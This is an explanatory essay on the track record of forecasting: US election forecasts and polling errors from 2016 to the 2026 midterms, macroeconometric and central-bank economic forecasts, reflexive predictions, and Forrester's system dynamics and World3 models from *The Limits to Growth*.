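*Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that on election day, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72 percent chance of winning, The New York Times 91 percent, the Huffington Post 98 percent and the Princeton Election Consortium 99 percent. Donald Trump won, so the Brier score for that one event, where lower is better, is 0.52 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.98 for Princeton, against 0.25 for a coin toss. Yet FiveThirtyEight's forecast of Clinton's national share of the two-party vote was off by 0.8 percentage points. She lost because the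 polls had overestimated her support in several close states at once.

Sam Wang, a co-founder of the Princeton group, blamed state polls for being wrong in a way not seen in earlier presidential elections. That explains why the forecast was wrong, but not why the group set the probability at 99 percent, which left almost no room for such an error. The forecaster who gave a 98 percent probability later wrote for the Center for Politics that selling such probabilities to the public was "at best a disservice".

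FiveThirtyEight's error on the national vote share was 1.75 points in 2020, more than twice as large as in 2016, and The Economist's was 2.1. FiveThirtyEight's forecast still looked better than in 2016 because it gave Joe Biden an 89 percent chance of winning, and his lead in the polls was big enough that he won despite the error. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, recalls that polls for the House of Representatives also overstated the Democrats' lead, putting it at about seven points when the party won by three.

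By the end of the 2024 campaign, the best-known models had Kamala Harris and Trump roughly level, while prediction markets leaned towards Trump. Trump carried all seven battleground states. The polls underestimated his support for the third presidential election running, though by less than in 2020. A sweep is compatible with a fifty-fifty forecast, because a small polling error shared across states can tip all the close ones the same way. But a forecast of 50 percent gets the same Brier score whoever wins, so 2024 provided little evidence of anyone's skill at picking winners.

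### The midterms of November 2026

In 2026 the polls instead underestimated Democrats. They put Democrats about nine points ahead in the national House vote, and ten days after the election Morris projected a win by about 14. Across House, Senate and governors' races, Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points, the fourth-largest miss since 1998. They did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, and by almost ten points in Georgia. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, lists two races in which the candidate ahead in the polling average lost, those for governor of Texas and senator for South Carolina.

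One possible cause of the polling error in 2026 is that many pollsters, to correct for having underestimated Trump, had begun adjusting their samples to match how people voted in the previous election. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, cites a Pew Research Center analysis which found that nearly 70 percent of national polls in 2024 adjusted for party or past vote. If many Trump voters then stayed at home in 2026, polls adjusted this way would have included too many Republicans.

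Morris blames a later step, in which pollsters decide which respondents are likely to vote. In Morris's own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, even though the polls had been adjusted for past vote. The final published poll had Democrats ahead by 12. Keeter (2026) adds in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democratic supporters were more willing to take surveys, so a shortage of Democrats among respondents is an unlikely cause. The turnout explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one pollster's data, and Morris chose the best-fitting group of respondents after the election. Morris acknowledges that the test would also miss Trump voters who had switched sides and were avoiding pollsters.

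Despite the polling error, most forecasters favoured the right party in both chambers. Prediction markets did too. In these markets people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 76 cents implies a chance of roughly 76 percent. On one of them, Kalshi, trading on the midterms passed $1.4 billion, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*, reported. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, gives these final chances of a Democratic majority:

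| Forecaster | Type | House | Senate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FiftyPlusOne | Poll-based model | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | Poll-based model | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | Prediction market | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | Prediction market | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | Poll-based model | about 93% | about 50% |

Democrats won between 255 and 260 of the 435 House seats, and 56 in the Senate. The ranking comes from Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, but the probabilities were public beforehand and anyone can check the arithmetic. A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on two outcomes, both won by the same party, so the forecasters that gave Democrats the highest probabilities were bound to rank highest. Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on all 95 days from August to the election. The model gave Democrats a higher probability than the market did each day, so a single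 result decided all 95 comparisons.

Models without polls picked the right winner in the House but mostly the wrong one in the Senate. Scott (2026), in *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms*, describes a collection of academic studies that used a range of methods, including AI "synthetic personas". All 12 House forecasts favoured Democrats, but most forecasters expected a narrow Republican majority in the Senate. One of the studies, Whiteley's *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data* (2026), used economic conditions and congressional results going back to the Civil War. Its model predicted 237 House seats and 47 Senate seats for Democrats, about 20 too few in the House and 9 too few in the Senate.

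The academics had a harder task because they published earlier. *ElectIt*, by Ebanks, Katz and King, allows a fairer comparison because it runs one model without polls, with national polls of the House vote, and with all available polls. With national polls included, the model still predicted that Democrats would win only about 54 percent of the two-party vote, a lead of eight points.

The naive forecast that 2026 would repeat the 2018 midterms did about as well on the House. In 2018, also under Trump, Democrats won the national vote by 8.6 points and took 235 seats. Fisher used 2018 as a comparison on election day, before the results were known. If Morris's projection is right, this benchmark missed the 2026 lead by 5.4 points and the polling average missed it by about five, so the polls' skill against the benchmark was about 0.07. Whiteley's forecast of 237 seats was barely closer to the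 result than 235. The benchmark deserves less credit than these figures suggest, though, because people had reason to expect another 2018 largely from the polls.

Some individual pollsters did much better than the average. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five firms' final polls in the closest Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed the lead by 2.1 points on average and Emerson by 7.15, although Emerson had polled only four of the six races. Forecasters average many firms' polls because they don't know beforehand which firm will be the most accurate.

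The markets had no obvious source of extra knowledge, since traders read the same polls and models as everyone else. *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control* (Gruca and Rietz, 2026) compared Kalshi with the older Iowa Electronic Markets, which cap how much each person can invest. Prices in both markets favoured a Democratic House but differed on the Senate, and neither market consistently moved before the other. Earlier research by the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that market prices add nothing to a forecast that already makes proper use of polls. In the 2026 figures, both markets were close behind the two best poll-based models, which fits that finding.

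### How many elections would it take?

*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) estimates how long it would take to tell a forecaster's skill from luck. It compares a forecaster who picks the right winner 75 percent of the time, as FiveThirtyEight did from 2008 to 2020, with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has only a 37.5 percent chance of being ahead, because the two often tie. That chance takes 24 elections, or 96 years, to reach 95 percent. Two good forecasters take far longer to tell apart. If the favourite's true chance of winning is always 89 percent, a forecaster who always says 89 needs 2,588 years to pull reliably ahead of one who always says 85.

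Counting states separately helps less than one might expect, again because errors are shared. Grimmer and colleagues show that after $T$ elections in $N$ states, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy, meaning how much luck can move it, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT}+\frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single state and $\rho$ is the correlation between states. More states shrink only the first term. If $\rho$ is 0.3, fifty states are worth about as much as three independent ones.

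They also found no clear winner when they compared real forecasts. From 2008 to 2020, poll-based forecasts missed the presidential vote share by an average of 0.9 points, and forecasts based on fundamentals missed it by 1.0. This comparison favours the fundamentals forecasts, because the researchers averaged at least ten of them each year before scoring them, which cancelled out some of the errors.

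In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman (2024) replied that scoring only wins and losses ignores most of the evidence. Forecasters also predict the margin of victory, and nobody with a sensible model would have given the candidates even odds before the 1984 landslide. Morris made a similar point in the same exchange, noting that a coin-tossing pundit would give Democrats an even chance in Wyoming. He proposed a tougher benchmark, which assumes each state will vote roughly as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested testing whether a trader who followed a model would make money in a prediction market.

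Grimmer and colleagues answered that a smarter pundit would make the wait even longer. Gelman largely agreed, and accepted that accuracy alone cannot choose between reasonable forecasts. The objection therefore undermines the rankings that forecasters publish after each election, but not the claim that forecasts beat coin tosses. Testing new models on old elections doesn't solve the shortage of elections. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) reports smaller errors in the swing states of 2020 than FiveThirtyEight's, but its model was tested after the results were known, while FiveThirtyEight made its forecast in advance.

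An overconfident forecaster can be identified much faster. Before the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28 percent chance of winning, and Princeton gave him 1 percent. His victory was therefore 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's.

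## Predicting economies with systems of equations

Economic forecasting has a much fuller record than election forecasting, because economic forecasters get new figures for output, prices and unemployment every few months, while election forecasters may wait four years for a result.

### A model with two equations

A macroeconometric model is a set of equations that describes a whole economy, with numbers estimated from past data. A very small one says that consumption $C$ depends on income $Y$, and that income is consumption plus investment $I$:

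$$C=a+bY$$

$$Y=C+I$$

The equation for income is true by definition in an economy with no government or foreign trade. The equation for consumption is a claim about behaviour, and the economist estimates $a$ and $b$ from past figures. Putting one equation into the other gives

$$Y=\frac{a+I}{1-b}$$

Suppose $a$ is 40 billion dollars, $b$ is 0.6 and firms invest 100 billion dollars. Income is then 140/0.4 = 350 billion dollars. If firms invest 10 billion more, income rises by 25 billion, to 375 billion, because people spend part of their extra income, which becomes income for somebody else.

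To forecast next year's income, the economist needs a figure for next year's investment, and this model doesn't supply one. If she guesses 110 billion and firms invest only 95 billion, her forecast is 37.5 billion too high even if both equations are perfect.

### Bigger models and the forecaster's judgement

The economist Lawrence Klein built several early models of the US economy. The best known, which he published with Arthur Goldberger in 1955, used yearly figures from 1929 to 1952. By the 1960s economists were building quarterly models with many more equations. Specialists wrote separate parts of the Brookings model, and its financial sector alone had nineteen equations, according to *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019).

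Some of the same people then worked on a model for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with academics led by Franco Modigliani and Albert Ando. The academics wanted to settle an argument with Milton Friedman about how much the money supply mattered, while the Federal Reserve wanted forecasts quickly. One of the Federal Reserve's directors worried about publicity for "strange results of early simulation runs of an untested model". The two groups kept separate versions of the model until 1969.

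Adding equations let economists examine more policies, but it also created more possible sources of error. Sims (1980) warned against building a large model one equation at a time, which these teams had often done.

Forecasters also adjusted their equations by hand. If an equation had recently predicted too much consumption, they lowered its constant, $a$, by the average error. In the small model, lowering $a$ from 40 to 36 cuts the income forecast by 10 billion. Backhouse and Cherrier found that critics regarded such adjustments as fudging, while the clients of commercial forecasters were paying for them. The adjustments seem to have worked, since forecasts from the Wharton model, a leading commercial one, were more accurate with them than without. A forecasting firm's record therefore reflects the skill of its staff as well as the quality of its equations.

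### Contests with simple rules

Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, describes some early tests. Carl Christ compared the first two versions of the Klein–Goldberger model with naive benchmarks, and the benchmarks were more accurate. Suits tested a later version against the same benchmarks and found the model more accurate. Jon Cunnyngham then used a stronger benchmark, an autoregression, which predicts a quantity from its own past values, and the benchmark was again more accurate.

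These studies used yearly models. Cooper fitted seven quarterly models to the same data and compared their forecasts for the same period, with no adjustments by hand. In the same year, Nelson tested the Federal Reserve's model in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (1972). In both studies, simple formulas that used only a quantity's past values often forecast it better than the large models did.

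Defenders of the models could reply that nobody used them without judgement. Over five years, the Wharton model's advance forecasts had been more accurate than those of several leading business economists. That record is evidence for the whole forecasting operation, including the forecasters' judgement, but doesn't show how much the equations contributed.

Exchange rates were even harder to predict. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Meese and Rogoff tested three leading models, which explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and, in one case, trade. They fitted each model to data from March 1973 onwards and began forecasting in November 1976, refitting the model every month. They also gave the models the actual future values of their inputs, which no real forecaster could have had. The benchmark was a "random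 walk", which in practice meant predicting no change in the exchange rate.

The benchmark did at least as well as the models in almost every comparison. The table shows the typical error (RMSE), as an approximate percentage, of twelve-month forecasts from versions of the models that used price levels instead of money supplies.

| Exchange rate | No change | Best of the three models | Skill of the best model |
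|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | −0.17 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 20.55 | −0.12 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.28 | −0.23 |
| Dollar/average of currencies | 8.65 | 9.45 | −0.09 |

Meese and Rogoff tried many other versions of the models. A few narrowly beat a forecast of "no change" for one currency at one forecast length, as some would by luck. The models were given the correct future values of their inputs, so bad guesses about those values could not explain the failure. The relations in the equations had either been wrong from the start or changed during the decade. "No change" was a poor forecast too, with a typical error of 18 percent for the yen.

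### When a policy changes the equations

Governments also used the large models to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) accepted that the models forecast well over short periods but argued that this gave no support to their policy simulations. The equations describe how people behaved under past policies. A new policy can change what people expect, which partly determines what they decide, so the equations may no longer describe their behaviour.

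In the small model, $b$ might be 0.6 because most past changes in income were lasting. If the government sends every household a single payment and says there will be no more, people may save most of it, and a forecaster who multiplies the payment by 0.6 would then predict far too much spending.

Lucas's most detailed case was a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits with an equation in which every tax change was permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants the credit to be temporary, so that firms will hurry to buy before it ends.

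Suppose a firm buys a new machine for $100. At the rates Lucas used, the machine loses 15 percent of its value in a year and the firm's cost of capital is 14 percent a year. Using the machine for a year therefore costs $29, which is the $100 price plus $14 for capital, minus the $85 the machine is worth at the end.

| | Price plus 14% | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
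| No credit | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent 10% credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| 10% credit this year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

A permanent credit also lowers the value of used machines, because new ones stay cheap, so it saves the firm only $2.90, compared with $11.40 for the temporary credit. An economist who relied on the equation for permanent changes would badly underestimate how many machines firms would buy under a temporary credit.

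Lucas also considered firms that expect credits to come and go. If a credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method predicts. If credits are frequent but always brief, the effect is about seven times the prediction. Lucas thought the true figures would be somewhat lower, because he had assumed that firms could adjust all their machinery within a year.

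Lucas applied the same argument to inflation. In the large models, a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But suppose sellers produce more when their own prices rise because they can't yet tell that all prices are rising. Once they expect the inflation, they have no reason to produce more, and the trade-off disappears. According to Lucas, the models had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way but missed the shift that followed.

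The argument proves that policy simulations can go wrong, but only evidence can show how large the error is in each case. Defenders of the large models looked for such shifts in behaviour and mostly blamed other causes for the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposed a compromise that kept the existing equations but let people's expectations respond to the new policy.

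Other economists built new models from the decisions of households and firms, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. A modeller specifies how much households value spending now over spending later, what firms can produce and how the central bank sets interest rates. She then calculates how much people would consume, rather than estimating $b$ directly. If the policy changes, she repeats the calculation.

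This answers Lucas's objection if the deeper numbers, such as households' patience, stay the same under a new policy and people form expectations the way the model assumes. The Bank of England's main forecasting model, COMPASS, is of this kind.

### Recessions and the crisis of 2008

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened 153 times, or in 12 percent of cases. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted only five of the 153, along with eight recessions that did not happen. By October of the recession year, the forecasts still missed 35 of the recessions.

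Forecasters did no better with the largest recession of the period. In January 2008 they expected the US economy to grow by about 3 percent in 2009, but it shrank by about 3 percent. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical to private ones across the whole sample.

Counting missed recessions is a harsh test because a growth forecast is often an average of the possible outcomes. If there is a one-in-five chance that output will fall by 3 percent, and otherwise it will grow by 3 percent, the average is growth of 1.8 percent. A forecaster who publishes that figure has "missed" the recession if it comes, even though her view of the risk was sound.

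At the start of the year before a recession, forecasters predicted about the same growth for the recession year as they did for other years, which suggests they had little useful early information. They began to lower their forecasts around the middle of that year, but too slowly. Forecasters rarely predicted a recession in April of the year before, but when they did, they were right in five of 13 cases (38 percent), well above the base rate of 12 percent.

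An and colleagues considered whether forecasters avoid predicting recessions because a false alarm would hurt their reputations. They found that forecasters also underestimate booms, which a fear of announcing bad news would not explain. Excluding recessions that followed currency or debt crises also made little difference to the results. A lack of information seems the more likely explanation, but the evidence is not conclusive.

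### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

After the pandemic, inflation rose far above almost all forecasts. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared six central banks' forecasts of inflation one year ahead. The errors below are root-mean-square errors (RMSEs) in percentage points.

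| Central bank | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

Private forecasters of British inflation did no better, with an RMSE of 4.67 in the later period. Their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's, so averaging the two sets of forecasts would have helped very little. Forecasters who rely on similar data and theories tend to make similar errors, as pollsters do.

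In August 2021 the Bank of England predicted that inflation would peak at 4 percent that winter and then fall. Inflation reached 10.8 percent in late 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) attributed about half of that miss to energy prices, which soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. In *Central reservations*, a June 2026 speech at the Bank, Taylor said other central banks had reached similar findings.

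These explanations need some caution, because the Bank estimated the effect of energy with a model it had improved after the event. They also leave out the Bank's errors after 2022, when it knew about the energy shock but still repeatedly forecast too little inflation and wage growth two and three years ahead. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank relied too much on "anchored expectations", the idea that people would go on expecting low inflation. This reliance is close to the weakness Lucas had identified in older models.

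Some errors came from the assumptions behind the forecasts. The Bank assumes that the government will do only what it has announced. In February 2021 it therefore assumed that the scheme paying furloughed workers would end on schedule, though an extension was widely expected. The government did extend the scheme, and the Bank's unemployment forecast was much too high. In November 2022 the Bank predicted a long, mild recession that never happened, and Bernanke again partly blamed its assumptions.

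Bernanke found COMPASS unsatisfactory and recommended replacing or thoroughly rebuilding it. Staff had used judgement to "paper over" problems in the models, and they usually made small changes to the previous forecast, which could hide real changes in the economy. He wanted the Bank to investigate its errors regularly and publish alternative scenarios.

One result was the 2026 evaluation, which compares the Bank's forecasts for 2015 to 2025 with several alternatives, using only data available at the time. In this table, a number above 1 means the alternative's error was larger than the Bank's.

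| Alternative forecast | Same quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inflation: autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation: outside forecasters | n/a | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank's inflation forecasts had a skill of about 0.17 against the autoregression one year ahead, and none at two or three years. The autoregression predicted unemployment one year ahead better than the Bank did. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) had also judged the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks. Both assessments of the inflation forecasts depend heavily on one surge in inflation, which produced most of the large errors in the period.

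The Bank gave COMPASS the staff's near-term forecasts but none of their other judgements. Its inflation forecasts were as accurate as the Bank's at one year and slightly more accurate after that. Its wage forecasts were much worse, with almost twice the Bank's error at one year. But the Bank tested the version it had adopted in February 2025, which had an improved treatment of energy. The designers of that version already knew that an energy shock had made the old forecasts badly wrong, so its forecasts were hindcasts, even though the Bank gave it only the data available at each date.

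The evaluation also found signs that the Bank had underestimated several basic relations, including the effects of wages on prices and of interest rates on inflation. The results are sensitive to the years chosen. If they are right, a model built on the decisions of households and firms can still get the size of such effects wrong.

### Forecasts that people react to

A central bank acts on its own forecasts, so a forecast can help to make itself false. If the bank predicts high inflation, it may raise interest rates and so keep inflation low. A forecast can also make itself true. If depositors believe a prediction that a sound bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. The sociologist Robert Merton named this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) examines when such prophecies arise.

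Some philosophers and economists concluded that correct public predictions of human behaviour might be impossible. *Reflexive Prediction* describes the worry that if a forecaster adjusts her forecast for people's reaction, they will react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end. In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved this conclusion wrong.

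Let $f(p)$ be the percentage of the vote a candidate will get if a forecaster publishes the prediction $p$. The published forecast is correct if

$$f(p)=p$$

Suppose the candidate would get 54 percent if nobody published anything, but loses half a point for every point by which the forecast puts her above 50, because some voters sympathise with the underdog. Then

$$f(p)=54-0.5(p-50)$$

If the forecaster publishes 54, the candidate gets 52, and if she publishes 52, the candidate gets 53, so both forecasts are wrong. But if she publishes 52.67, the candidate gets 52.67. She can find this number by solving the equation before she publishes anything, so she doesn't have to keep correcting her forecast.

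A solution exists whenever the reaction $f$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the vote. The vote can't be lower than the forecast at $p=0$ or higher than it at $p=100$, so without jumps the two must be equal at some $p$ from 0 to 100. The 1954 papers used a more general theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers predictions of many quantities at once.

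The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster can't find it without knowing how voters will react. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that voters may move towards the leading party or the trailing one, and that published studies differ on how strong both effects are. If voters in the example rally to the leader by half a point instead, the correct forecast is 58. If the forecaster publishes 52.67, the candidate will get 55.33, a larger miss than if she had ignored the reaction and published 54.

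The reaction to a forecast may also change abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose that when a forecast gives a candidate 50 percent or more, some of her supporters stay at home and she gets 48, but when it gives her less, they turn out and she gets 53. Every possible forecast is then wrong. A large electorate will usually react more smoothly because people differ, but a run on a bank or a currency can start suddenly.

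Economies add a further difficulty because people learn from prices and other news as well as from the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole market economy under uncertainty and found that, even in well-behaved cases, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

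## Modelling cities and the world with feedback loops

Economic forecasters estimate their equations from past figures and rarely look more than three years ahead. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, wanted to model decades of change in companies, cities and eventually the whole world. He called his method system dynamics, and he was more interested in how the parts of a system affect one another than in matching data.

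### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the people in a city or the oil in the ground. A flow adds to a stock or takes away from it, as births and deaths do. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. A larger population has more children, so it grows faster (positive feedback). It also eats more food, and if food runs short, deaths rise and growth slows (negative feedback).

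Delays make these loops harder to control, because a late correction can continue after it is no longer needed. Hayes (2012) describes one of Forrester's early examples, in which companies went through waves of hiring and layoffs because managers reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales.

Suppose 100 people live on 1,000 units of a resource that never renews itself. Each person uses one unit a decade. Births add 30 percent to the population every decade, and the percentage who die is the same as the percentage of the resource already gone. If $P_t$ is the population in decade $t$, $R_t$ the resource left and $u_t$ the share used up, then

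$$P_{t+1}=P_t\,(1+0.3-u_t)$$

$$R_{t+1}=R_t-P_t$$

By decade 1 the population is 130 and 900 units of the resource are left. A tenth has been used, so 10 percent of people die over the next decade, and the population grows by only 20 percent, to 156.

| Decade | Population | Resource left | Share used up | Population if deaths respond a decade late |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0% | 100 |
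| 1 | 130 | 900 | 10% | 130 |
| 2 | 156 | 770 | 23% | 169 |
| 3 | 167 | 614 | 39% | 203 |
| 4 | 153 | 447 | 55% | 217 |
| 5 | 114 | 295 | 71% | 196 |
| 6 | 68 | 181 | 82% | 137 |

Growth stops once 30 percent of the resource is gone, but people keep using what is left, so deaths keep rising and the population falls. Modellers call this overshoot and collapse. With a delay, the population climbs to 217 instead of 167, and the resource is gone by decade 6.

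### A model city

Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969) grew out of discussions with Boston politicians and businessmen. In a passage quoted in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, Forrester recalls that John Collins, the city's former mayor, had recruited them. The book's model tracked a city's businesses, housing and workers, and in it people moved to the city whenever it became more attractive than other places.

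The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer from the Computer* (1971) describes how Forrester tested job training in his model of a city. He assumed a perfect programme, which cost the city nothing and turned 5 percent of its underemployed people into skilled workers each year. In the model, newcomers took almost all the benefit, while the extra skilled workers competed for jobs and housing. He concluded that even this programme would be of questionable value to the city.

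Low-cost housing had the worst results. Forrester explained in an MIT interview, *Jay Forrester SM ’45 part 2*, that it used land where businesses could have created jobs, and also attracted people who needed jobs. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, he extended the argument to government programmes in general, which he thought often had the opposite of their intended effect.

These results depend on how readily people move to a better city, which Forrester had to assume. They also describe outcomes for the city rather than for everyone the policy affects. A family that moves in and finds work may be much better off even if the city's unemployment rate stays the same. And if every city trained its workers, people would have less reason to move.

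### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

In June 1970 Forrester went to a meeting of the Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, scientists and officials concerned with global problems. According to Hayes, he sketched a model of the world's economy and ecology on the flight home and had a working version within weeks. Forrester published a revised version, World2, in *World Dynamics* (1971). A team led by his colleague Dennis Meadows then built a more detailed model, World3. (In AI research, "world model" now also means an AI system's learned representation of its surroundings.)

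*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented World3 to the general public and had sold more than three million copies by 1982.

World3 links population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. It treats humanity as one average population, with no countries or individuals. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) counts 12 stocks, and the 1972 book mentions about a hundred causal links.

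The team had good data for some links and almost none for others. For the effect of pollution on life expectancy, they drew several possible curves and tried each in the model. The choice made little difference to the overall pattern, so they settled on the guess that ten times as much pollution would have almost no effect and a hundred times as much would have a great effect.

The "standard run" assumed no great change in values or policies. In the model, as mines are depleted, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting resources and has less to invest. Eventually it can't replace worn-out machinery, and industrial output collapses. Farming and health services, which depend on industry, decline too. The population keeps growing for a while because birth rates respond slowly, and then falls.

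When the team next doubled the resources, growth lasted a little longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. In the small example above, doubling the resource likewise delays the population's peak only from decade 3 to decade 5. Cutting the resources needed per unit of output to a quarter didn't prevent World3's collapse either. In one run that avoided collapse, the team combined better technology with limits on births and industrial output, and the population levelled off at about six billion.

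### Was it a prediction?

Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". They compared them to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, but not exactly when or where. They left the vertical scales off the graphs to discourage precise readings. In effect, each run forecast a pattern given its assumptions, but could not reliably date it.

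*The Limits to Growth* was much less cautious about the pattern itself. It said that without major changes, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century", and that the most probable result was a sudden decline. This is a strong claim, even though it is conditional and nobody can fully test it before the 2070s.

Many readers nevertheless thought *The Limits to Growth* predicted disaster much sooner. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) traces one false claim, that the book predicted resources would run out by 1990, to a 1972 review. The United Nations Environment Programme repeated the claim thirty years later, and other writers dismissed the book because the disaster hadn't happened. Herrington points out that the turning points in all the book's scenarios come after 2000.

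The modellers had made misunderstandings more likely by publishing a popular book before their full technical account, which appeared in 1974, although they had shared the equations with other researchers before then. Nordhaus (1992) attributes the book's eager audience partly to worries about population and pollution, and then to the rise in oil prices after 1973.

### The argument over technology

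The Yale economist William Nordhaus had attacked Forrester's earlier model in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973). He objected that Forrester had not based the model's relationships on data or empirical studies, and had left out technological progress and the replacement of scarce materials by plentiful ones. Forrester, Low and Mass replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974) that Nordhaus had misunderstood the model and misused the data he tested it against.

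Other economists, including Robert Solow, criticised World3 for having no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less, recycle more and look for substitutes. Herrington answers that prices still leave out much of the cost of pollution and resource depletion, and that governments subsidise fossil fuels. This defends the pollution scenarios better than the standard run, because a mining company has an obvious reason to charge more for a scarce metal, while a polluter often pays nothing.

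A group at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom* (1973), a detailed critique of *The Limits to Growth*. The group added continuing technological progress to parts of World3 that lacked it and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The 1972 runs had mostly treated better technology as a single large improvement, such as a fourfold cut in resource use in 1975.

In the small example, if each person's resource use drops to a quarter once, at the start, the population peaks in decade 7 instead of decade 3, but still falls. If use per person halves every decade, the population never falls. The equations for births and deaths are the same in both cases.

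The modellers replied that several of their scenarios assumed faster technological progress than history would justify. In a 2004 version of World3, one scenario assumes that technology improves by 4 percent a year. The simulated world no longer collapses, though output eventually declines because the technology becomes more and more expensive. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether each further improvement will cost more than the last, and by how much. Running World3 cannot settle this, because the modeller enters those costs as assumptions.

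Critics also found that small changes in the model's numbers could greatly alter its results. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, confirmed this by repeating some of their tests, but the altered runs still overshot and collapsed. This supports the modellers' view that the feedback loops matter more than the exact numbers, at least for the changes he tried. His tests don't refute the Sussex group's finding that a change to technology in the model did alter the pattern.

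Creative Computing (1976) reported that Dennis Meadows defended the numbers by saying that the model matched trends from 1900 to 1970. Growth was almost continuous in that period, so the match gave little evidence about what would end the growth.

### Fifty years of data

In 2008, 2012 and 2014, Turner compared the 1972 scenarios with later data, and each time found that the standard run matched the data most closely. But he used only three of the book's 12 scenarios and left out the one with doubled resources.

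Herrington included it. She compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with data on ten variables, including population, food and pollution. A scenario's level had to be within 20 percent of the data and its recent rate of change within 50 percent, and it had to pass a test of average error. The table shows how often each scenario was closest, counting ties for every scenario involved.

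| Scenario | Outcome in the model | Times closest |
|---|---|---:|
| Past trends continue (the standard run) | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| The same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Twice the resources and very rapid technological progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Rapid progress and limits on births and industry | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

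No scenario passed for two of the variables. Only one of the two scenarios that did best overall leads to a collapse. Herrington acknowledges that these two hardly differ before 2020, which is about when her data end.

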